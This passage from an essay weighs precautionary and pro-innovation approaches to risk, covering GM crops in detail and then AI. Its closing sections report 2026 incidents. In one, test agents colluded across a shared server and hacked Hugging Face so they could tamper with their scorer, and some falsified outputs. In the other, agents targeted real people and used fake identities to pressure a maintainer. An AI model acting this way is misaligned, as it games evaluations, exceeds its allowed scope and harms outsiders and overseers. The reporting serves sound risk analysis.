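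1. Guard the freedom to innovate. Whoever proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof.
2. Use objective methods, such as explicit forecasts and review panels.
3. Consider every reasonable alternative, including doing nothing, and count the opportunities a restriction would cost.
4. Take everyone's interests into account and let the people concerned contribute.
5. Use methods no more complex than necessary.
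6. Set priorities. Human life comes before other species, immediate threats before distant ones, proven threats before hypothetical ones, and irreversible effects before passing ones.
7. Restrict an activity only if its potential harm is both significantly probable and severe, and then only in proportion.
8. Respect people's different values and let them make their own tradeoffs where possible.
9. Treat technological risks on the same basis as natural ones.
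10. Set a date for looking at the decision again.

The third and ninth rules answer Sunstein's complaint that precautionary thinkers ignore the dangers of restriction, and the tenth matches the European Commission's demand for review. The first makes the approach less neutral than it looks, because putting the burden of proof on restriction biases decisions toward change whenever the evidence is thin. An earlier version from that July, also called *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), criticizes precaution for the opposite bias, toward the status quo.

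More makes no exception for catastrophe, and his rules conflict when applied to one. A technology that might cause human extinction gets high priority because the effect is irreversible, but low priority because the threat is hypothetical and usually distant. Nobody can prove a threat of extinction by experience, so proven threats would always come first.

The seventh rule has a similar problem. A one-in-10,000 chance of extinction means an expected loss of 800,000 lives. A regulator who doesn't consider that chance "significant" can't restrict the technology under this rule, even though the sixth rule requires her to prefer the measure with the highest expected value. Because More doesn't define "significant", two regulators could follow his rules and disagree about whether to restrict an AI system that both think has a 0.4% chance of ending humanity.

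His usual remedy for harm also fails in such a case. For technologies with both good and bad effects, the July text recommends compensation and remediation instead of prohibition. A factory can compensate workers made ill by a chemical, but nobody would be left to compensate after extinction. The writer Kevin Kelly later reduced the ten rules to five on his site The Technium. The first is anticipation, the strategy that Wildavsky distrusted.

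### Permissionless innovation

Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, applies a similar default to regulation. He argues that governments should allow experiments with new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm, and should deal with problems as they develop. He wants clear evidence of actual harm before officials step in, and expects people to adapt through new habits, education, social pressure and existing law.

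Ruin-based precaution doesn't apply to many of Thierer's examples. Taxi commissions tried to stop Uber and Lyft, and in 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered the company 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 genetic test. Neither case involves a plausible threat to civilization, so the bounded version would leave both to the same weighing of costs and benefits that he recommends.

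Readers of his first edition asked when precaution makes sense, so he added a section to answer them. He accepts "at least a light version" of the precautionary principle when a new technology threatens harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He suggests calling this an "anti-catastrophe principle", and gives uranium and bazookas as examples of things governments rightly restrict. He also thinks caution is easier to justify for human cloning and genetic experiments, because they raise moral questions about what it means to be human.

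A table in the same section adds a criterion to this exception, that the harm be "highly probable". Uranium fails this criterion, since most potential buyers would not cause a catastrophe, yet Thierer supports restricting it. A few pages later he writes that "immediate, irreversible, or catastrophic" outcomes should concern policymakers, which seems to require only one of the three. Human extinction caused by AI easily meets that standard, but it is not "highly probable" if the chance is 5%, and it may not be immediate either.

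### Deutsch's charge of blind pessimism

Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), describes precaution as "blind pessimism", the policy of avoiding everything not known to be safe. Its opposite, blind optimism, is acting as though one knew that nothing bad would happen. He concedes that nobody seriously advocates either as a universal policy, but thinks the assumptions behind both creep into people's plans.

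Deutsch argues that the precautionary principle itself favours innovation. Past civilizations that failed were poor and knew little, so caution about innovation only kept them vulnerable. A pessimist has to believe that the present is an exception and that people now know enough to stop safely. No one can be sure of that, so the precautionary principle, applied to this belief, would favour the policy that would have helped in the past.

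Alan Forrester's *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* uses this argument against Taleb and colleagues. Any of our present knowledge may be wrong, by any amount, so a world that refuses a technology may also be heading for disaster. The only remedy is to get better at inventing and criticizing ideas. Forrester adds that evolution doesn't protect people either, since the Black Death arose without genetic engineering and killed between 30% and 60% of Europe's population. Deutsch and Forrester give no rule about the burden of proof, but on their view a proposal to hold back a technology needs as much criticism as a proposal to go ahead with it.

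This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that refraining is safe. It is weaker against the bounded version, which doesn't require people to avoid everything whose safety is unproven. Deutsch's appeal to the past has the same limit as Wildavsky's, because it covers only innovations that humanity survived. If people can mistake a huge error for a small one, as Forrester says, they have a reason to try new things where even a huge error can't affect everyone.

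The need for knowledge also does not justify every way of getting it. A government can fund a laboratory that designs vaccines and forbid one that makes viruses deadlier, even though both produce knowledge.

### Who decides that a case is exceptional?

The table compares the four approaches with ruin-based precaution.

| Approach | Burden of proof | Evidence that counts | Response to harm | Rule for catastrophe |
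|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | Innovators need not prove that no harm will occur | Experience, and net benefit overall | Correct the fault and recover | Guard against the most dangerous threats |
| Proactionary principle | On whoever proposes a restriction | Available science, with proven threats first | Compensate and repair | No separate rule, though irreversible effects get some priority |
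| Permissionless innovation | On whoever proposes a restriction | Clear evidence of harm, and cost-benefit analysis | Adapt, and apply existing law | Light precaution if strict criteria are met |
| Deutsch's view | No explicit rule | Whatever survives criticism | Create the knowledge to solve the problem | None, because restraint may also end in disaster |
| Ruin-based precaution | On the innovator, if ruin is possible | Near-certainty of safety | Too late for a response | Refrain |

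Thierer comes closest to the bounded version because he also singles out harm that is both catastrophic and irreversible. But he differs on how probable and imminent the harm must be, and he would weigh the benefits.

The demand for high probability is the hardest of these criteria to defend. If a technology would save a million lives but had a one-in-8,000 chance of causing human extinction, it would on average kill as many people as it saved. A regulator who restricts technologies only when extinction is highly probable will therefore approve some that Thierer's own cost-benefit analysis would reject. Immediacy is a better criterion when people can still act later, but a poor one for a technology that nobody can withdraw after release.

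Even if Thierer dropped both criteria, he and Taleb and colleagues would still disagree whenever the evidence was too weak to show either danger or safety. Thierer would allow the technology, and Taleb and colleagues would forbid it. The choice of default therefore decides the cases in which people know least, including most disputes about ruin.

Each side also distrusts the people the other relies on to judge risk. Thierer argues that journalists, interest groups and established companies gain from exaggerating fears of new technology. Short points out that corporations, governments and unions have often cut corners or hidden information to protect their short-term interests, and that Wildavsky says little about fairness to people injured by others' errors. Both complaints are reasonable, but the possibility of ruin makes Short's more serious, because a ruinous error would kill people who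 never agreed to the trial.

One compromise is to let the burden of proof depend on how far an error could spread. Wildavsky's default would apply to tests whose worst result stays in one field or building, and the innovator would have to provide more evidence of safety before each larger release. This keeps most of the benefits of trial and error, but somebody still has to judge whether the early trials are contained, and those trials would miss harm that appears only at large scale.

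### Use in AI policy

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the approach to AI without an exception for ruin. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) names the precautionary principle as an enemy and lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. He writes that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and that these deaths are a form of murder.

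Andreessen is right to count deaths from delay, which people with omission bias overlook, but he then has to count deaths caused by AI the same way. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, so a ten-year delay would mean ten million deaths. A 0.125% chance of killing all eight billion people has the same expected death toll. On these figures, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points, and we can't determine whether it would from a general argument for innovation.

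Opponents of regulation have also used Wildavsky's work. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, criticized California's AI safety bill SB 1047 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. AEI (2024) objected that the bill's supporters seemed to believe a government committee could choose the proper safety measures, and cited *Searching for Safety* on the limits of doing so. Supporters could reply that the bill required developers to write their own safety plans, and that it concerned mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Wildavsky would have supported acting in advance against some harms of that size. The bounded version wouldn't cover most of them, because a society can recover from a $500 million loss.

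The US federal government moved toward permissionless innovation in 2025. In January President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July, called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Successful challenges would leave fewer governments able to decide that a case is exceptional.

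*Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, a commentary on the EU's draft AI rules, calls the choice between the two philosophies a false dichotomy. The draft banned a few uses, such as subliminal techniques that could cause harm, and relied on transparency and codes of conduct for many others. The White House plan mixed the approaches too. It recommended that government experts test the most advanced models for national security risks, and that federally funded laboratories order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. This screening is meant to prevent even a first engineered pandemic, so it can't wait for evidence of actual harm.

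## How has the ruin argument against genetically modified crops held up?

Taleb and colleagues apply their argument in most detail to genetically modified (GM) crops. Farmers have grown these crops commercially since 1996, so there are now 30 years of harvests to judge the argument by. Nearly all GM crops are herbicide-resistant, insect-resistant or both. Herbicide-resistant plants survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so farmers can spray a field to kill the weeds without killing the crop. Insect-resistant plants carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) and make a protein that kills certain insects when they eat it.

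### The case against GM crops

Taleb and colleagues apply their precautionary principle to GM crops because the plants spread and breed with wild relatives, which nobody can undo. They add that companies don't test the ecological effects in the wild before release, or test the foods on people before selling them.

They also object that engineered genes skip the slow, local testing of selective breeding. They say American regulators consider what is known about the added protein but not how it affects the rest of the plant's chemistry or how it changes farming. Monoculture, the growing of a single crop over large areas, makes these problems worse because the same mistake is repeated in every field.

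Taleb, Read and colleagues don't predict any particular disaster from genetically modified crops. When the biologist Trevor Charles asked them for evidence, they answered in *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014) that the point of the precautionary principle is that "we do not need evidence of harm".

### Can pollen spread ruin?

The Parrott Lab, a crop genetics group at the University of Georgia, replied that the ruin argument requires two events that are both close to impossible. First, a gene would have to move into other crops and make them so desirable that farmers all over the world planted the same variety. Then a new disease would have to destroy that variety everywhere. Breeders have to fit each variety to the local temperature, soil and day length, which takes far more than a few genes, so no variety has ever grown everywhere. Few strains of plant disease, if any, occur everywhere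 either, and farmers can protect a crop with chemicals while breeders develop a resistant one.

This is a good answer to one scenario, but Taleb and colleagues never committed to that scenario. They could say that the real danger is one nobody has thought of. No biologist can rule out a disaster that nobody has described, but that is equally true of every other crop. *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb's odd views on GMOs through a precautionary lens* excerpts an article in which Ropeik, a risk specialist, complains that none of the studies cited in the 2014 paper points to ruin.

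When Charles asked for a mechanism, the closest Taleb and colleagues came to naming one was a list of three systems in which failures spread: banks, power grids and populations exposed to a disease. In each, the harm itself moves along the connections. A bankrupt bank leaves unpaid debts that bankrupt its lenders, a surge at one relay station overloads the next, and a sick person infects others. Pollen carries a gene from one field to another, but the gene need not harm the plant that receives it or anything nearby. A gene for herbicide resistance, for example, gives a wild plant an advantage only where someone sprays the herbicide. The crops are connected, but the comparison with banks doesn't show that a failure would spread between them.

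The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), accepts that people should have essentially no tolerance for risks to civilization, apart from contrived cases such as a one-in-a-trillion chance, but he disagrees about the biology. He points out that ecosystems devastated by invasive species have settled into a new balance instead of collapsing, and he thinks GM crops are far less risky than invasive species. He also uses the 2014 paper's comparison with falling against its conclusion, arguing that a series of small genetic changes need not add up to a catastrophe, just as a hundred falls from one foot don't injure someone the way a single fall from 100 feet would.

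Taleb and colleagues argued that an invasive species at least evolved in some ecosystem, whereas a GM plant never had one and so is foreign everywhere. That seems exaggerated. Maize that makes a Bt protein is still maize, grown in fields where farmers have long grown it, and the protein comes from a soil bacterium. Their answer about the falls is better, because their principle depends on scale. By 2015, GM varieties covered 83% of the world's soybean land, which is a large change. At that scale, any serious flaw would affect a great deal of food, but the scale doesn't make a flaw more likely.

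### Engineering compared with ordinary breeding

GM crops deserve special treatment only if they are riskier than the crops farmers would grow instead. Many of those crops come from mutation breeding, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause thousands of random mutations in seeds, then keep the plants with useful ones. *Is Nassim Taleb a “dangerous imbecile” or on the pay of anti-GMO activists?*, on the website of the Genetic Literacy Project, which supports agricultural biotechnology, counts more than 2,500 such varieties and says breeders can release them widely without any required testing.

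In *Nassim Taleb's Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped "GMO" pseudo-category*, published by the Genetic Literacy Project, the philosopher Giovanni Tagliabue compares similar plants made by genetic engineering and by mutation breeding. Both methods have produced a potato that lacks a certain type of starch and a maize that tolerates a herbicide, though the two maize plants tolerate different herbicides. Ruin-based precaution would forbid the engineered plant in each pair and permit the other. Ordinary breeding has accidentally produced harmful plants, including a toxic potato called Lenape and a celery that gave people rashes. Tagliabue concludes that regulators should judge every new variety individually, regardless of how it was made.

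In their reply to Charles, Taleb and colleagues cite a 2004 report by the US National Academy of Sciences that ranked 12 techniques by how likely they are to have unintended effects. Three of the four riskiest are forms of genetic engineering, which supports their view, but the riskiest is mutation breeding. One form of engineering, in which a bacterium transfers a gene from a closely related species, is ranked as less risky than ordinary crossing between closely related plants. The ranking therefore doesn't separate engineered crops from the rest.

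They answer that the ranking concerns genetic effects and might differ for effects on whole plants or ecosystems. A mutated plant with serious defects will probably fail before anyone grows it widely, whereas an engineer can keep a plant healthy while introducing a hidden danger. This is plausible for some changes, but it is a hypothesis about particular plants that biologists would have to test. It also conflicts with their claim that no amount of biological expertise can replace an analysis of probabilities.

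Taleb and colleagues have also changed their definition of the dangerous category. In the 2014 reply, it covers any plant whose genes someone has altered in a targeted way. On their project page, they say that they mean transgenic plants, which contain transferred genes, and that these belong in a different class of risk from other modifications. Gene editing can switch off or alter a plant's own gene without adding one from another species, so a gene-edited crop would fall under the principle by the first definition but not necessarily by the second. Treating transferred genes as special makes some sense, because a gene from a distant species can give a plant a new ability. But moving a gene from one potato to another is also a transfer, and it might do no more than crossing the two would.

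Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth write in *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology* that the Cartagena Protocol, an international biosafety agreement, singled out organisms with a "novel combination of genetic material" made by modern biotechnology, regardless of the product's risk.

### Is monoculture a separate problem?

Charles objected that farmers also practise monoculture without GM crops. Taleb and colleagues replied that they had listed engineering and monoculture as separate sources of risk, and that GM seeds had helped promote it. They also accept that monoculture of ordinary crops is a systemic danger, and recommend more diverse farming.

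There is little evidence that GM crops caused monoculture. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by 20 specialists, reports that the diversity of crops grown in the United States has declined since 1987, nine years before commercial planting of GM crops began. The committee found no studies that had tested whether GM crops contributed. They may have, because rootworm-resistant maize is easier to grow year after year without rotation, but changes in crop prices might also explain the decline. The genetic diversity of the main crop varieties did not appear to have fallen since 1996. Daily Maverick's *Why Nassim Taleb's anti-GMO position is nonsense*, an opinion article, claims that it has risen.

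A ban on GM crops would leave most of the danger from monoculture in place. A disease that kills one variety of wheat will do as much damage whether or not that variety is genetically modified, and the potato blight of the nineteenth century spread without any genetic engineering. If monoculture could lead to ruin, the bounded version would also require governments to restrict the ordinary crops that feed most people, and doing that quickly could cause a famine. A more diverse food supply is a good aim, but governments can pursue it without a ban by paying farmers to plant a greater variety of crops, GM or not.

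### What the National Academies found

The committee heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 documents and comments from the public. Its evidence came mostly from maize, soybeans and cotton in the few countries that had grown GM varieties for a long time. The table gives its main findings for the first 20 years.

| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Human health | No sign of higher risk than from the equivalent non-GM foods |
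| Insecticides | Farmers sprayed less on Bt maize and cotton |
| Herbicides | The weight used per hectare fell at first, but in general the fall did not last |
| Insects on farms | Bt fields tended to have more diversity than sprayed fields without Bt |
| Yield | Smaller losses to pests and weeds in some conditions, but no faster growth in average US yields |
| Environment | No conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems |

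On health, the committee could compare countries because some had been more cautious than others. People in the United States and Canada had eaten GM foods since the mid-1990s, while people in Britain and western Europe had eaten very little. If the foods caused a common disease, its incidence should have risen faster in North America. The committee found no such difference for cancer. Diagnoses of coeliac disease and autism had risen in both Britain and the United States. The data on obesity, diabetes, kidney disease and food allergies did not support a link to GM foods either.

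This is useful evidence against a large effect, but the committee acknowledged that the data had several sources of bias. Many animal-feeding studies were too small to detect modest differences, and any new food may have subtle effects that careful testing misses. A 1% rise in a common disease could easily go undetected among the other differences between American and European lives. Such a rise would be a serious harm, but societies could recover from it, so under the bounded version ordinary cost-benefit analysis would apply.

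Taleb and colleagues expected GM crops to bring more pesticide into food, while the Daily Maverick article denies that they increase pesticide use. Insecticide use fell with insect-resistant crops, but the early fall in herbicide use with herbicide-tolerant crops did not last. The weight of herbicide used is also a poor measure of danger, because some herbicides are much more toxic than others. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the herbicide glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, but the European Food Safety Authority then judged it unlikely to cause cancer in people.

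### Resistance and gene flow

GM crops have also caused harms that spread. Weeds in many places have evolved resistance to glyphosate because farmers who spray the same herbicide every year kill the susceptible weeds and leave the resistant ones to reproduce. In India, the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, is now widely resistant to two Bt proteins.

American regulators slowed the same process in insects by requiring that the plants contain a high dose of the Bt protein and that farmers grow some plants without it nearby, known as a refuge. Suppose one in 1,000 copies of an insect gene is a resistant version. About two insects in 1,000 then inherit a resistant copy from one parent, and only one in a million inherits it from both. A weak dose would spare both groups, but a high dose kills the insects with only one resistant copy. The few survivors will probably mate with the many ordinary insects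 from the refuge. Their offspring have only one resistant copy, so they die when they eat a Bt plant.

The committee judged that this strategy appeared to work, and that resistance had emerged on farms that lacked high doses or refuges. This history can be read as supporting Taleb and colleagues, because local mistakes became widespread problems that nobody can fully reverse. It can also be read as evidence against them, because people foresaw the mechanism and had a remedy, which required knowledge of insect genetics. The damage so far has also been the loss of a useful tool, which leaves farmers roughly where they were before they had the crop.

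Genes from GM crops have also escaped. Taleb and colleagues cite a 2013 atlas of places where GM plants had spread uncontrolled. Low levels of GM material also turn up by accident in seed and food sold as non-GM, and the National Academies committee expected the resulting trade disputes to continue. So Taleb and colleagues were right that people can't fully contain the genes. The disputes have cost farmers and exporters money, but nobody has shown that the escaped genes threaten a whole ecosystem.

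### Famine and Golden Rice

Defenders of GM crops often argue that the world needs them to prevent famine. Under the bounded version, that would put a risk of ruin on both sides. Taleb and colleagues call the famine argument a red herring and compare it to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policy, and point out that the United States turned more than 40% of its corn, enough to feed two-thirds of a billion people, into ethanol.

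Refusing the GM crops already on sale would probably not have caused a global famine. The National Academies committee found that those crops could protect a harvest from pests but had no greater potential yield than other varieties. It also doubted that GM crops alone could solve the problems of poor farmers, who need credit, storage and access to markets. But ending hunger by other means doesn't require giving up GM crops, as the Daily Maverick article notes about ethanol, and future varieties might matter more as the climate changes. Novella adds that a ban would harm the environment, since farmers would have to rely more on other methods, which may use more land or pesticide.

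Golden Rice is a clearer test of the harm caution can do. Scientists engineered the rice to contain a substance that the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of this vitamin can blind and kill children in poor countries. Taleb and colleagues say that governments can add the vitamin to food in traditional ways, without anyone having to accept unknown risks. They also criticize a trial on Chinese children that lacked proper consent, and suspect agribusiness of promoting the rice for profit. The Daily Maverick article answers that several companies gave free access to their patents for humanitarian purposes. Neither the trial nor the companies' motives are evidence of whether the rice could cause ruin.

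To estimate how many deaths a delay causes, researchers have to decide how many children the deficiency kills, how many families would eat the rice, how well it would protect them, and what other programmes would have done. Suppose that the deficiency kills 10,000 children a year in a country, that 40% of affected families would switch to the rice, and that it would prevent half the deaths among their children. The rice would save 2,000 lives a year, so a ten-year delay would cause 20,000 deaths. If only 5% of families switched, the delay would cause 2,500. If vitamin supplements would have saved three-quarters of the same children, both figures would fall by three-quarters.

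These invented figures show why a single estimate of the harm from delay can mislead, but they also show how much risk would justify the delay. With eight billion people alive, 20,000 is the expected number of deaths from a one-in-400,000 chance of human extinction. A regulator who compares expected deaths should accept the delay only if the rice adds at least that much risk of extinction.

There is little reason to think the chance is as high as one in 400,000. A more nutritious grain doesn't obviously help a rice plant survive in the wild, so the added genes would have no clear advantage over the existing ones. The National Academies committee also warned against generalizing from existing GM crops, noting that a change in nutrition would probably not have the same environmental effects as herbicide resistance. By the same reasoning, a trait that helped a plant resist drought or disease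 in the wild would deserve closer study than Golden Rice.

### What 30 years without ruin show

Taleb and colleagues give almost no weight to a short record of safety, but how much evidence 30 safe years provide depends on the size of the risk. If the yearly chance of ruin is *h*, the chance of going 30 years without ruin is (1 − *h*)³⁰.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Chance of 30 years without ruin |
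|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% |
| Zero | 100% |

Thirty safe years are fairly good evidence against a 5% yearly chance of ruin. Someone who began by thinking 5% and 0.01% equally likely should now favour 0.01% by more than four to one. The record barely helps distinguish 0.01% from zero, because 30 safe years are about equally likely under both. Evidence against 0.01% as strong as the current evidence against 5% would take about 15,400 safe years, longer than people have farmed.

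Even a 0.01% chance of ruin each year would matter, because if ruin means human extinction, the average loss would be 800,000 lives a year, far more than any plausible estimate of the number of lives GM crops save. So defenders of the crops can't rely on the safety record alone, and need biological reasons to think the chance is much smaller. But 30 safe years with a mutation-bred wheat would also leave a 0.01% yearly chance possible, and few people would ban the wheat for that reason.

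The record is weaker than the table suggests. Farmers planted little GM seed in the first years, so those years tested the crops less than recent ones did. The calculation also assumes that ruin would appear quickly, but a harm that took 50 years to develop would not have appeared yet.

The absence of smaller disasters can be stronger evidence of safety than the absence of ruin. In many fat-tailed systems, a loss ten times as large is about ten times as rare. If GM crops had a 0.1% yearly chance of destroying the whole world harvest and followed this pattern, they would destroy at least 1% of it in about one year in ten. The chance of seeing no such loss in 20 years would be about 12%, while the chance of avoiding ruin would be 98%. The National Academies committee, looking back over 20 years, reported no such loss. Taleb and colleagues could reply that fragile systems may withstand every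 shock below a threshold and then break at once, without any smaller disasters first. They would then need a reason to think that a GM crop could push agriculture past such a threshold.

The record also covers only the traits that farmers have planted widely, in fewer than ten crops by 2015. It provides little evidence about the safety of a plant engineered to outcompete its wild relatives, just as safe experience with aspirin provides little evidence about the safety of the next drug. Anyone proposing such a plant would have to show how far its genes could spread and what effects they would have.

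## Does AI differ from earlier technologies that were feared as ruinous?

Several feared technologies, including GM crops, have so far caused no ruin. People who doubt that AI is dangerous often cite this history to argue that fears about AI are probably mistaken too. The strength of this argument depends on what people feared in each case and why it didn't happen.

### Engineered bacteria, grey goo and electric wires

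In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments. They admitted that they were judging potential harm with very little data.

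In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under rules that became stricter as the estimated danger rose. Some experiments would have to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976. Researchers then tested the danger by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, and found it far less infectious there than in the virus itself. Given results like these, the agency relaxed its rules in stages from the late 1970s.

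In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described grey goo, microscopic machines that would build copies of themselves from whatever material they found. His evidence was a calculation. If each machine makes one copy every 1,000 seconds, the number doubles 36 times in ten hours, and one machine becomes more than 68 billion. With unlimited material, they would outweigh the Earth within two days. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that people should give up research that could lead to such machines.

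Nobody has built a self-replicating machine that could feed on the landscape. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturers would have no use for one and that nobody was likely to make one by accident. The fear faded because the technology didn't arrive, so the case offers little evidence about what would happen if it did.

Electricity was dangerous from the start. New Yorkers were already afraid of the high-voltage cables over their streets when a lineman named John Feeks died in the wires above a lunchtime crowd in Manhattan in October 1889. Thomas Edison, who was selling direct current, argued that alternating current was too dangerous for cities. New York cut down unsafe wires, companies buried or insulated others, and the United States had a national electrical code by 1897. These safeguards made electricity much safer, but people had feared local harms such as shocks and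 fires, not the end of civilization.

### What do false alarms prove?

In a 2024 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses a version of the argument based on coffee, which people once feared and now consider safe. He replies that other warnings came true, such as those about tobacco and leaded petrol, which many people ignored until both products had done enormous harm. To use this history as a guide, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored warnings, and he doubts anyone has done so. Anyone who looks for false alarms will find some, whatever the true proportion is.

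Alexander finds the same flaw in an argument on his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. This shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is hardly evidence that superintelligent AI is possible.

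A better version of the argument would count only fears of ruin. Suppose historians found 20 technologies that serious people had expected to end civilization, and all 20 turned out to be safe. At 95% confidence, that record would still be compatible with a chance of ruin as high as about 14% for each technology. Ruling out the 5% chance that the median AI researcher gave would take about 60 false alarms, and ruling out the superforecasters' 0.38% would take nearly 800. Even then the list would be biased, because if a technology had killed everyone, no one would be left to add it.

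The three cases also differ too much to count as repeated trials of the same thing. Electricity's harm stayed local, and grey goo, which would have spread, never existed. Recombinant DNA is the closest match to AI, because it was a real technology with a plausible way to spread. Physicists settled the fears about igniting the atmosphere and about colliders mostly by calculation, but researchers settled the fear about recombinant DNA by running the feared experiment in a sealed laboratory, with bacteria that couldn't survive outside it. So it matters a great deal whether people can test AI as safely.

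### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticized the probability estimates for AI catastrophe, compare AI with electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They object that both utopian and dystopian visions treat AI as "a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

*AI as Normal Technology* bases its argument on separating invention, innovation and diffusion. In slides of the same name, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Companies invent a language model, then build a code editor with it. Individuals start making simple apps, and people later change how they work to take full advantage of the technology. Each stage takes time, so a sudden jump in what models can do need not cause a sudden change in the world.

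The essay calls the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. It also argues that a system would have to perform reliably in less important settings before anyone let it make consequential decisions, so dangerous faults would show up early. For catastrophic risks it recommends resilience, which was also Wildavsky's answer to unpredictable dangers.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this view, restating it in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. The guide argues that AI's benefits and risks arise when it is deployed rather than when it is developed, which gives companies, users and governments several chances to intervene. Their later essays, listed in *At a glance*, include one from May 2025 denying that any threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. Another, from August 2026, reports early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't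 yet do open-ended AI research.

### The case that AI is different

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by running programs and using websites. If one approach fails, it tries others. Developers can run thousands of copies at once, and each copy can act on any computer it can reach. Bacteria also copy themselves, and electric grids are also networks, but neither searches for ways around a safety barrier.

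In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which counters the complaint that only outsiders are afraid. Insiders' warnings aren't unique to AI, however. Berg and his colleagues also warned about their own research, and later experiments suggested that they had been too worried.

A company may also gain from a frightening reputation. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. On the other side, *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Neither accusation shows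 who is right, and the events of 2026 are better evidence.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt of METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and wrote an independent report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

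The test measured how well models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a program with a known weakness. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were impossible because the weakness couldn't be exploited. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents offline and separate from each other, but they all installed software from one shared server.

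On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in folders on that server. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined in. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days, and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents used previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and they took credentials and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own monitoring detected the intrusion and that its log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events.

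The agents gained nothing from the attack. They had quickly worked out how the test generated its flags, and most already had the right one. But some had read a paper on the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had found the flag. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents most often wrote in their reasoning that they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

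Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and took no part. Another stopped because the attack would harm infrastructure outside the task, then continued after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) warns against describing such behaviour in human terms. It attributes the attack to reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend), extreme persistence and unauthorized communication.

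The investigators' evidence has gaps. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and they had to rely on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had falsified, though the cases the investigators found were small tests.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

A second incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the first. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of 122 runs the agents went beyond the challenge and targeted real people and organizations.

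AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a real open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

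AISI found no resulting harm. It attributes the behaviour partly to its own mistake in the prompt, which in some runs made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when the prompt was correct. AISI also doesn't know when the agents reasoned as if their targets were real and when as if they were part of the test. Its figures therefore can't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

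### Are these failures that teach?

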